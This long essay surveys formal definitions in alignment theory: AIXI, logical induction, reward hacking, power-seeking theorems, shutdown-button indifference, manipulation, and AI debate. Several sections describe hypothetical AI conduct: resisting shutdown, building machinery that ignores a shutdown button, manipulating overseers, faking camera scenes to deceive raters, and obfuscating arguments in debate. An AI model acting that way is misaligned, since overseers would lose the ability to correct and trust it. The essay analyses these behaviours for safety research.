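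For any policy that a program can carry out, such as doing nothing, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no further reward once the agent deviates. In some programming languages this environment has a very short program, so AIXI starts out assigning it a high probability, say 10/11. AIXI then expects a reward of at most 1/11, or about 0.09, if it deviates. It therefore keeps following the policy as long as the policy's expected reward stays above 0.1. While it does, this environment behaves exactly like the normal one, so AIXI never sees evidence against it.

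This agent can do worse than chance. If AIXI earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets every third bit right and the others wrong, AIXI will average 1/3 per bit, while guessing by coin toss would average 1/2. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another choice of weights that stops a computable version of AIXI from acting at all.

The same trick works on the intelligence score. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, gets close to the maximum possible score in some language. An AIXI built with different weights scores almost zero in some language where other policies score almost 1.

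Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these languages are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to exclude them. One could require that a language be easy to translate into a standard one and back, but someone would have to choose the standard, and the test isn't always strong. In the example above, a program from the original language needs at most 4 extra bits to run in the bad one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to the whole approach because it rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor to justify giving simple environments more weight.

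Leike and Hutter also examined a standard that AIXI was known to meet. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but so is every other policy. If two policies act differently after some history, there is an environment that produces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts like the first policy and 0 forever to any other. The second policy therefore can't match the first in every environment, and the same argument applies to any pair of policies. Hutter's theorem was true but gave no information about AIXI in particular, just as the formula that Lipton's acquaintance wanted to prove gave none about his operating system.

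Other standards had different problems. One requires an agent's behaviour to approach the best possible in every computable environment, and no agent can meet it. A weaker version requires this only on average over time. Some agents meet that version, but they have to explore so much that they take actions they expect to be disastrous. An agent can even meet it by falling into a pit it can't climb out of, since everything it does there is equally good. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a *relative* theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of language. Still, whatever the language, AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, though not of the ones it never tries.

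### Outside the world it acts on

AIXI's other well-known fault is that it treats itself as separate from its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating the player. AIXI can learn that its rewards have stopped, but it has no hypothesis in which something in the world rewrites its policy, as a person with access to its computer could.

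Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant start from this criticism in *Embedded Agency* (2019). They contrast Alexei, who plays a game from outside, with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on. Emmy is made of the same kind of stuff as her world, which may contain copies of her. She is also smaller than her world, so she can't hold a complete model of it in her head. They say they understand how Alexei works, and want to understand Emmy equally well. They divide the problem into four parts: how she should make decisions, how she can model a world that includes her, how she can trust a successor or an improved version of herself, and how she can keep her own parts from working against her.

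The definition of AIXI causes problems even when only two AIXIs interact. Each considers only environments that a program could simulate, and no program can simulate the other AIXI, so neither considers the environment it is actually in. Adding the second agent's policy to the possibilities the first considers doesn't help, because this changes what the first agent does, which changes what the second should expect, and so on.

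The most direct repair is to have the agent predict its own actions as well as its observations, using the same weighted average over programs for both. Wyeth and Hutter found that nobody had proved the usual assumption that this would fail. They showed that in a very simple environment, where each reward equals the last action (0 or 1), there are sequences of actions for which the modified agent never learns this rule, although the original AIXI would. The proof uses a sequence chosen to cause this failure, and the agent might never act that way. A small change to how the agent calculates probabilities also lets it learn any environment that involves no chance. The fault may therefore be milder than people had assumed.

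A more successful repair uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, even programs that consult the oracle themselves. It avoids contradiction because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly ½. Suppose a program asks whether it will output 1 with a probability above ½, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. A definite "yes" or "no" would be wrong. But if the oracle tosses a fair coin to choose its answer, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the case where the oracle may answer at random.

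Benja Fallenstein and colleagues used such an oracle in 2015 to define a version of AIXI that can include agents like itself among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated. A known procedure comes ever closer to what this agent would do, and no one has shown that such a procedure exists for the original AIXI. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear what the theory implies about an agent that improves itself. Work on these oracles continues, for example in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026).

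*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues including Hutter, describes an agent that assigns weights to whole universes, each containing both the agent and everything around it. A universe with two copies of one agent has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated agents, so the agent gives it more weight. The agent's own choices are therefore evidence about what similar agents will do.

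This changes its behaviour in the *prisoner's dilemma*. In one version, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. But if an agent thinks that the other player will make the same choice as it does with probability p, it expects 3p from cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p from defecting, so cooperating is better when p is above 5/7. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence about the other player's. Meulemans and colleagues argue that it is rational for an agent that is part of the world it predicts.

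They acknowledge that problems remain. The agent is still uncomputable, and all the agents must share an oracle, so some of their agreement is built in. They also don't explain how an agent could safely change its own goals or how it makes decisions. And the repair may make Leike and Hutter's problem worse. Like an agent outside the world, an agent inside it can believe that a particular action will be punished, but it can also believe that departing from its routine would be strong evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. It then never departs from the routine, so it never finds out that the belief is wrong.

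### Probabilities for mathematical facts

An agent that is smaller than its world also can't work out everything that follows from what it knows. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, as it implies every mathematical truth. Anyone whose beliefs obey the theory must then be as sure of that digit as they are that 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good recognized the problem in 1950.

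*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) lists seventeen requirements that people have proposed for a good reasoner under this kind of uncertainty. Several earlier attempts to make them exact had failed.

- Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that the rule about implication should apply only once someone has proved the implication. That leaves open what probabilities to use before the proof.
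- Haim Gaifman's 1964 definition requires beliefs to be consistent after infinite thought. A reasoner could meet this and still be certain that a program will output 0 and also certain that it will output 1, right up to the moment the program finishes.
- Bruno de Finetti's older standard was that no bookmaker should be able to offer a set of bets on which you are sure to lose. But a bookmaker who knows one theorem that you don't can do this, so only someone who knows all of mathematics meets the standard.
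- Hutter and colleagues defined a set of probabilities with many attractive properties in 2013. The same year Will Sawin and Demski showed that no program can even approximate it.

Gaifman had also asked that a reasoner who sees more and more examples of a true general claim become certain of it. Sawin and Demski proved a more general result, that no computable method can do this while also meeting a weak form of consistency and never becoming certain without proof.

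### The logical induction criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues kept de Finetti's idea but limited the bookmaker. In their imagined market, a share of a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The reasoner's probabilities are the prices, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Each day a slow process publishes more theorems, and *traders* buy and sell shares using strategies that a program can compute in polynomial time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out that the polynomial-time limit isn't essential.

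Let Tᵢ be a trader's purchases on day i, including the cash it spends, and let W be any assignment of truth and falsehood that the theorems published so far don't rule out. The trader *exploits* the market if the values

W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ), for every day n and every such W,

have a lower limit but no upper one. In other words, it can make unlimited profits while risking only a fixed amount. A *logical inductor* is a set of daily prices that no trader of this kind exploits.

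If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, a trader can buy one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 and gains 50 cents a day forever after. Traders can also profit from inconsistent prices without knowing which statements are true. Suppose at least one of two statements must be true, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10.

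Cryptographers had repaired the definition of a pseudorandom generator in much the same way, by considering only feasible programs. Without such a limit, nothing computable could meet either definition. With the limit, Garrabrant and colleagues could prove that a computable logical inductor exists. Their algorithm combines the traders into one and searches for prices at which this combined trader would not trade. For that to work, each trader's orders have to change gradually as prices change. Otherwise, a trader could buy the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents, sell it at any other, and make money at every price. If its orders must change gradually, there is some price in between at which it neither buys nor sells.

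They designed the algorithm to meet only two of the seventeen demands, that a program can compute it and that nobody can exploit it in practice. Ten more follow. For example:

- Prices settle down, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability.
- If a program can quickly write out a series of theorems, the inductor eventually learns to trust each new one by the day it appears, even if the proof would take vastly longer.
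- If the digits of π really are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.
- The inductor has accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs, and expects its future ones to be better.

The proofs use trading arguments. For example, if the price of new theorems kept dropping below 90 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and make a profit of at least 10 cents.

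Garrabrant and colleagues gave up one demand, Gaifman's. A logical inductor never becomes certain of a statement that has no proof. If a general claim is true but unprovable, the price the inductor assigns it stays below $1 by some fixed amount, however many examples turn up.

*Logical Induction* lists other gaps too. The algorithm is extremely slow, and nobody can calculate how long it will take to learn a given pattern. It has no way to choose which questions to work on. It may not give sensible answers about what would follow if a known theorem were false, which matters for an agent that considers actions it will turn out not to take. Most of the guarantees are about what happens eventually, and Rogaway made the same complaint about asymptotic security. The prices can be nonsense for the first million days and still meet the criterion. Even so, *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents logical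 induction as one answer to the problem, ten years after it appeared.

### How the faults came to light

People knew about the main faults in both cases almost from the start. Hutter stated that AIXI was uncomputable when he introduced it, and Good saw what was wrong with ordinary probability 66 years before logical induction. People took longer to notice that Pareto optimality is an empty criterion. For thirteen years they could cite Hutter's theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal in its favour without noticing that an agent that does nothing is Pareto optimal too.

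Proofs exposed the less obvious faults, which were often found by the people who had proposed the definitions. Hutter, for example, co-wrote the 2015 criticism and both of the 2025 papers about agents that are part of their own world. Unlike with TLS, no product had to fail first. This is only partly reassuring, because nobody could run these agents, so there was no product to fail.

Much survived each change. The agent of Meulemans and colleagues still averages over programs weighted by their length, and logical inductors still satisfy Gaifman's consistency condition in the limit. It is hard to identify anyone harmed by the delay, since statisticians went on using ordinary probability and engineers built learning systems without AIXI.

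Hutter began with an agent, and theorists then looked for standards that it met, one of which turned out to be worthless. Researchers on logical uncertainty instead started with a list of requirements and found out which ones conflicted, so Garrabrant and colleagues already had a list to check their criterion against when they proposed it.

### Agents that nobody can build

*Deconfusion*, a short explanation of this kind of research, gives the usual defence. Researchers have strong intuitions that certain things should have a formal definition, and they expect that building robust applications will first require becoming less confused about those things. It acknowledges that the work hasn't succeeded yet. Garrabrant and colleagues add that an ideal can help people understand a rougher method that approximates it. Their example is Ray Solomonoff's uncomputable method of prediction, on which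 AIXI is based. It combines many predictors, giving more weight to accurate ones and less to complex ones, and practical programs that do something similar often work well. Garrabrant and colleagues don't show that the inventors of those programs got the idea from Solomonoff.

*We are confused about agency*, written by a researcher in the field, is less hopeful. It argues that self-improving systems based on theory tend to be impractical compared with cruder machine learning. It also argues that even approximations to AIXI become opaque as they run, so a better theory of agents wouldn't by itself let people see what a system is doing.

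The objection matters more for positive results than for negative ones. Leike and Hutter's argument about the fearful agent applies to any agent that chooses actions by averaging over possible environments in this way, if someone can set the weights freely. AIXI gets stuck even with unlimited computing power, so a faster computer wouldn't help a smaller agent with the same beliefs. The positive results are harder to transfer. Meulemans and colleagues note that current AI models resemble their agent in predicting both actions and observations. But their guarantees require the true universe to be among the agent's hypotheses, and they expect any practical system to violate that condition. They don't know whether the system's predictions would then get slightly worse or much worse.

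## Alignment theory's definitions of unsafe and safe behaviour

AIXI and logical inductors are ideals of competence. Alignment researchers also want to say exactly what makes an agent dangerous or safe, and over time they have proposed formal definitions of three concepts. An agent engages in *reward hacking* when it does well on the measure its designers gave it but badly at what they wanted. *Power-seeking* means gaining or keeping the ability to achieve many different goals. *Corrigibility* is readiness to accept correction.

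### When a proxy is hackable

A program playing a boat-racing game once drove in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed the first formal definition of this kind of failure. It compares policies by their *return*, the total reward that each can expect. The true reward describes what the designers want, and the proxy is what they train the agent on. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

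J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the return. In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 |

This proxy is hackable, because switching from C to B raises the proxy return from 1 to 2 and lowers the true return from 2 to 1. But it isn't a terrible proxy, because an agent that starts with A and looks for the highest proxy return ends up with B, which has a higher true return than A. The definition ignores where the agent starts and which changes it is likely to make. Skalse and colleagues chose this because nobody can predict what path training will take.

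The paper's example of a household robot shows how strict the definition is. The robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each room it cleans. The proxy is the same except that it gives nothing for the kitchen. If the robot can only choose whether or not to clean each room, the proxy is unhackable. But if it can also toss a coin, it could clean the attic on heads and do nothing on tails, which gives an expected return of 0.5 on both rewards. Always cleaning only the kitchen gives a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. Switching from the kitchen to the coin toss therefore raises the proxy return and lowers the true one, which makes the proxy hackable.

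Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent can choose at random, something like this happens with every proxy except those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that rank all policies equally. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so with any other proxy, some small change to a policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. The first kind of exception is about as hard to write down as the true reward, and the second teaches the agent nothing. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't help. Other unhackable proxies exist if the agent has only a finite list of policies to choose from, as the robot did before it had a coin.

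The same paper calls the definition "arguably too strict". If a dishwashing robot could solve climate change, doing so would have a low proxy return and an enormous true return. Switching back to washing dishes would raise the first and lower the second, so it would count as hacking, even though a robot learning to wash dishes will never solve climate change. Skalse and colleagues nevertheless concluded that reward functions learned from data are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because nearly every proxy is hackable in this sense, including those that work well. They acknowledge that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and that people had usually avoided hacking in practice.

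### A definition with a starting point

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted a definition of reward hacking that applied only to reasonable proxies. An agent that maximizes the exact opposite of the true reward does harm, but nobody would call that reward hacking. They also wanted the definition to specify how bad the result has to be. Their definition does both by referring to a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving.

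1. The proxy must have a positive correlation with the true reward over the states and actions that occur under the base policy.
2. It is hackable if some policy that maximizes it has a lower true return than the base policy.

If the proxy in the table meets the first condition, it is hackable when the base policy is C, because the agent would switch to B and do worse, but not when the base policy is A. Whether the proxy is hackable therefore depends on what the designers would otherwise have done, and that is usually the comparison they need.

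One of their tests used a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars among many human drivers. The designers wanted short commutes, and the proxy was average speed, which normally rises as commutes get shorter. But cars trained to maximize average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely.

The definition also led to a theorem about prevention. Let r be the correlation, and measure both gains over the base policy in standard deviations. Then

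true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

where χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy in the states it reaches and the actions it takes there. If r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and the proxy gain is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4 and the proxy gain is still 1, the bound is −0.25, so the agent might do harm. Designers can therefore penalize the agent for straying too far.

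Developers of language models already use a penalty like this, but it compares only the probabilities of actions, so it can miss large differences in outcomes. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy can give only slightly less insulin than usual at each step and still leave the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties in five settings. The figures are median true rewards, and higher is better.

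| Setting | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | Usual penalty | Penalty based on χ² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Robot watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

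In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and maximizing it without a penalty gave a worse result than the base policy. The results for the penalties somewhat overstate how well they would work in practice, because they use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose it that way. The "true" reward for the language model was only a larger learned model, and an agent could hack that too with enough optimization.

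The theorem applies only to policies that stay within what the base policy sometimes does, so it gives no guarantee about an agent that does something entirely new. Still, the new definition distinguishes cases that the old one treated as the same, and other researchers can use it in proofs. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses it to show that a repaired reward function isn't hackable.

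The flaw in the 2022 definition therefore led to a better definition within two years. The paper that proposed the 2022 definition also exposed the flaw, by proving how little could satisfy the definition, and that theorem is still true. The only misleading conclusion seems to be the paper's remark about safe optimization, which a careful reader could correct from the rest of the paper.

### POWER and what "most" means

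A common argument for AI risk is that power helps with almost any goal, so a capable agent will seek it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to make this precise, and their main theorem appeared in the version published in 2021. They defined the POWER of a state s as the average, over many possible reward functions R, of how well an agent could do from there:

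POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V_R(s) − R(s)].

V_R(s) is the greatest total reward the agent can expect starting from s, and γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever gets ½ on average, so that state has a POWER of ½. An agent that can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages ⅔. With three states to choose from, the average is ¾.

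The theorem counts reward functions instead of averaging over them. In a simplified version of Pac-Man, the player can die at once by running into a ghost, or stay alive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Any three different rewards, say 10, 5 and 0, can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. A fruit gets the 10 in four of them, so most assignments make it best to stay alive.

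More generally, suppose that relabelling the states would turn one set of long-run outcomes into part of a larger set. For any reward function, at least as many ways of shuffling its rewards among the states favour ending up in the larger set as in the smaller one. Shutdown is typically a single state that the agent can't leave, so if there are at least two other states where it could remain forever, more shuffles favour avoiding shutdown than accepting it.

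The theorem requires finitely many states and an agent that always knows which state it is in, acts optimally, and cares only about its average reward in the very long run. The two sets also can't share states with the agent's other long-run outcomes.

POWER doesn't appear in the statement of this theorem, so someone could replace its definition without losing the result about shutdown. An option can also have more POWER without being better for most goals. Suppose one option is worth 100 for one goal in ten and nothing for the rest, while another is worth 1 for every goal. The first has the higher average, 10 against 1, but the second is better for nine goals in ten. Turner and colleagues give an environment where, for this reason, seeking POWER isn't optimal for most reward functions.

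### From "most" to "probably"

The paper concludes that optimal agents of this kind "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". It also acknowledges that some shuffles may be more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. If designers deliberately give shutdown the highest reward, it doesn't matter how many other assignments would have favoured survival.

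Other work dropped such qualifications. Skalse and colleagues cite the paper as proving that optimal policies tend to seek power in *most* environments, but it proves this only for environments with certain symmetries, and says only that many environments have them. In the abstract of a June 2022 thesis, Turner (2022) also went further than the theorems, suggesting that because most goals conflict with ours, an agent "would very probably resist correction".

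About a month later Turner recognized a different problem. The theorems describe policies that are optimal for a reward function, but training with a reward doesn't necessarily produce a system that tries to maximize it. Turner had spent thousands of hours on theorems about optimal policies, and has since called it a serious error not to listen to a colleague who thought studying them was misguided. Turner added warnings to the 2021 paper but continued to value the mathematics.

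The thesis had already extended the theorems beyond optimal agents. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli showed that the counting argument needs only a decision procedure that people can *retarget* by changing its settings. Suppose each setting that makes the procedure choose A can be shuffled in n ways that make it choose B, and all the resulting settings are different. Then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. In Pac-Man n is 2, because one can swap death's reward with the cherry's or the apple's. The result also covers a procedure that learns the rewards by trial and error.

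One of the paper's own examples shows that the result depends heavily on what people count. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five first moves. If a procedure picks the move with the highest immediate reward, four times as many settings favour one of the other moves as favour "down". If every move except "down" is fatal, most settings therefore lead to death. One finds that most settings favour survival only by shuffling the rewards of later outcomes instead of those of first moves.

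The result applies even to a procedure that picks an outcome at random, though such a procedure hardly seeks anything. Here the word "power-seeking", which Turner later came to distrust, suggests more than the theorem proves.

A reader of the later paper found that comparing options by "most" can also produce a cycle. Suppose that, under three settings, option A scores 1, 2 and 3, option B scores 3, 1 and 2, and option C scores 2, 3 and 1. A beats B under two of the three settings, B beats C under two, and C beats A under two. The reader suggested comparing total scores instead, which makes all three options equal, and Turner welcomed the idea.

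Flaws in the definitions of power-seeking therefore led both to better mathematics and to misleading conclusions. The counting argument survived in a more general form. Thorstad points out in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that leading arguments that AI systems will seek power rely on the claim that power is useful for almost any goal. The misleading conclusions matter because readers would give a lot of weight to a theorem that seemed to prove this claim. Turner and Tadepalli don't fully close the gap between reward and goals either. They say in a footnote that they use "reward function" somewhat loosely, as if it described what a trained agent wants.

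### Indifference to a shutdown button

One response to the risk that agents will resist shutdown is to design an agent that won't. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI would take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the detonator went off, so that it would have no reason to take control of either.

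Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, developed this into a formal proposal. They admitted that they weren't yet sure what corrigible behaviour involves, but thought that an agent with a shutdown button should meet at least five requirements:

1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the pressing.
3. It has no incentive to cause the pressing.
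4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious approach is to give the agent one utility function, U_N, for normal work and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down once someone has pressed the shutdown button. Suppose normal work is worth 10, shutting down is worth 0, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The agent's expected utility is 5, so it would give up nearly 5 to make sure that nobody presses it. If shutting down is worth 20 instead, the agent will try to get someone to press the button, perhaps by misbehaving.

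Utility indifference adds a correction to the second case:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button,
U = U_S + f if someone does,

where f = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed], calculated separately for each action the agent could take first. In the example f is 10, so the agent expects 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that it will shut down when told to, and won't give up anything in its normal work to change the chance of being told.

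They also proved that it fails the fourth requirement. Imagine that the agent is writing software for heavy machinery. Machinery that obeys the shutdown button is worth 10 in normal work and 0 if someone presses the button. Machinery that ignores the button is slightly quicker to program and worth 10.01 in normal work, but −1,000 if someone presses the button. The correction for the second kind is 10.01 + 1,000 = 1,010.01, so the agent expects 10.01 whether or not someone presses the button. It expects only 10 from machinery that obeys, so it builds machinery that ignores the button.

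The other flaw is that the agent can gain by having its button pressed after bad luck. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it just waits, it expects 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] is 10. The agent therefore expects 10 and builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its button might instead do something destructive after bad news so that people would press it. Both incentives violate the third requirement. For a similar reason, the agent has an incentive to interfere with people who would shut it down after *good* news, which violates the second.

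Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about counterfactuals might fix the second flaw. They found the first harder to fix because the fourth and fifth requirements conflict. An agent that works exactly as it would if nobody could press the button can't also spend effort ensuring that whatever it creates can be stopped. Even U_S is hard to specify. If the agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping every machine at once could injure people nearby, but dismantling everything safely could take days.

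Later researchers proved that indifference does remove the agent's incentive to control the shutdown instruction, in one formal sense of "incentive". They also found further gaps. For example, the agent needn't make sure it receives the *correct* instruction. In 2025, Elliott Thornley proposed instead to train agents to prefer one outcome to another only if they run for the same length of time in both. Such an agent might prefer earning $3 in an hour to earning $2 in an hour, but have no preference between any one-hour outcome and any two-hour one. Thornley proved that, under some further conditions, such an agent ignores how likely it is to run for a longer or shorter time when it makes decisions.

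The flaws in utility indifference seem to have helped research without misleading anyone. The people who developed the proposal published proofs of its faults alongside it and called the problem "wide-open" in their abstract. Their small model with one button made the faults easy to find.

### Advice and manipulation

The shutdown problem is only part of corrigibility. Soares and colleagues also wanted an agent that doesn't manipulate its programmers. They warned against simply penalizing deception, because an agent with a reason to deceive people would then look for ways to mislead them that its definition of "deception" doesn't cover. They preferred to remove the agent's reason to deceive, but didn't define manipulation.

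Eleven years later, there is still no agreed definition. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, from May 2026, Steven Byrnes reviews the candidates. One of them, which Max Harms proposed as a stopgap in 2024, compares what people want with what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. Harms knew that it would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy.

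Another candidate definition of manipulation uses an idealized version of a person, one who has unlimited time to reflect in good conditions. An AI manipulates the person if it pushes them away from what their idealized version would conclude, and advises them if it pushes them towards that conclusion. Byrnes thinks this definition is worth considering, but has no idea how to train an AI to want something so abstract.

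A third option is an AI that provides information without caring what people end up wanting. Byrnes finds this close to the ordinary idea of manipulation, but he wants AI systems to explain difficult new findings about alignment, and he doubts that anything can teach well without caring whether its students understand. A doctor can arguably care whether a patient understands the risks of an operation without caring whether the patient agrees to it, but Byrnes thinks beliefs and desires are too entangled for this to work reliably.

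Developers could also give up on a definition and have the AI learn which conversations people consider acceptable. But an AI that talks to many people for years could gradually change what they consider acceptable, so Byrnes doesn't trust this approach to restrain a system with strong goals of its own.

Researchers have so far rejected definitions of manipulation because of their faults, without finding a better one. The narrower definitions of corrigibility, which are about shutdown, are still called "corrigibility". An agent could meet one of them and still manipulate people about everything except the shutdown button.

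## Can alignment theory find its errors in time?

Researchers rejected the proposed definitions of manipulation by thinking of cases where the definitions fail. In other fields, people often discovered such cases when attackers broke a cipher or two thermometers gave different readings, and the corrections could take decades. Nobody can test a definition on an AI system far more capable than people until someone builds one, and by then it may be too late to revise the definition. For now, alignment theorists mostly have to think of counterexamples themselves.

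### Builders and breakers

Paul Christiano described one way to do this in *My research methodology* (2021). He thinks of a training method that might stop an AI system from deceiving people or resisting correction, then tries to think of a plausible story in which the method fails. If he finds one, even an unlikely one, he rules the method out and looks for another.

For example, suppose people watch videos predicting the results of an AI system's plans, and the system carries out the plans they rate highest. In Christiano's story, the system understands the cameras better than the raters do, and it finds a plan that makes the cameras show a convincing fake scene. The scene looks better than any result the system could really achieve.

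The stories also have to withstand criticism. For a later method, Christiano imagined a system that had learned to simulate the world atom by atom. He then noticed that this was impossible because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. But a less extreme version of the story, in which the system's model of the world is merely alien to people, raised the same problem for the method.

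Christiano likes this approach because it is usually quicker to think of one way a method could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. He compares it to the early days of modern cryptography, when people told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret and only gradually arrived at definitions such as semantic security. But he notes that nobody can fully specify a story about the world, whereas a theorist who thinks an algorithm will be slow on some network can write down the whole network. He put the chance of finding a method with no plausible story of failure at 25–50%, and didn't expect a proof of safety even then.

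A convincing objection can also take years to have any effect. In one of Christiano's main proposals, AI assistants help people judge a system's work. In the comments, the researcher Rohin Shah recalled that by about 2016 people had asked how this would let someone who knew only one of the two languages supervise a translator. Shah thought the story that later sent Christiano looking for a new method was mostly a clearer and more general version of this objection. Christiano replied that he had known of ways the proposal could fail almost from the start, but until mid-2017 he still thought it might work without many big changes.

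Christiano and his colleagues later presented the method as a dialogue between a Builder, who makes proposals, and a Breaker, who attacks them. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022), Abram Demski treats this as a cooperative game. The Breaker looks for implausible assumptions and gaps in the argument, and a good counterexample rules out many similar proposals. Both sides talk informally at first. If the Breaker can find only technical objections, the idea is probably worth making more formal. Demski also suggests using the game to decide what to define, since words such as "agent" and "optimization" keep coming up where people get stuck.

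He doubts that the definitions always have to be True Names, and gives the *quantilizer* as an example. This agent takes possible actions from some trusted source, such as what a person might do, ranks them by how well they should work, and picks at random from the top 1%. No action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in the source. If one in a million of the source's actions would be catastrophic, each of the agent's choices has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being catastrophic, whatever "catastrophic" means. The guarantee disappears if the agent picks from the top millionth instead. The theory therefore doesn't need an exact definition of a catastrophe, but it does need a limit on optimization, which it supplies.

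One reader thought the game pushes people towards strange proposals. Suppose developers reward a system for approaching diamonds. A Breaker can object that the system might learn to pursue the reward signal instead, and the Builder may then abandon simple training for something much more complicated. But whether the system would learn this depends partly on how networks learn, which people can investigate. Demski answered that the Builder is free to make that argument, and that people can return to an idea they gave up too soon. People can do so, but the rules give them no particular reason to run an experiment to find out what the system would learn.

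### Three versions of debate

The history of AI *debate* shows what this kind of criticism can achieve. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for different answers to a question while a person judges which answer is right. They hoped this would let people supervise systems that know more than they do.

They supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory. Suppose the question is whether the first player in some game can force a win within 20 moves. If each move has 10 possible replies, a full proof has to cover about 10²⁰ lines of play. In a debate, one system claims that the first player can win and plays that side, while the other chooses the replies, so the judge has to check only one game. If both systems play perfectly, the truthful one wins. More generally, a judge with polynomial time who reads a single argument can settle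 the problems in NP, the class where a correct "yes" has a short proof. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

The weak point is the assumption of perfect play, because a real debater can't search 10²⁰ games. In 2020, after trials in which people debated physics problems, Beth Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater could exploit this. They called it the *obfuscated arguments problem*. An argument might have 1,000 steps, one of them false, with neither debater knowing which. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong, but has to point to the mistake, and a guess has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The judge can't just reject such arguments, because a sound argument of 1,000 steps would look the same.

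In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras redesigned debate so that the honest debater needs only a feasible amount of work, even against an opponent with far more computing power. In the simplest version, one system writes out a calculation of, say, a million steps. The other repeats it and points to the first step where the two calculations differ, and the judge checks that step. But this assumes that the question has a feasible step-by-step solution which both systems can carry out and whose steps a person can check. A system that reaches its answer by something like intuition may not have such a solution.

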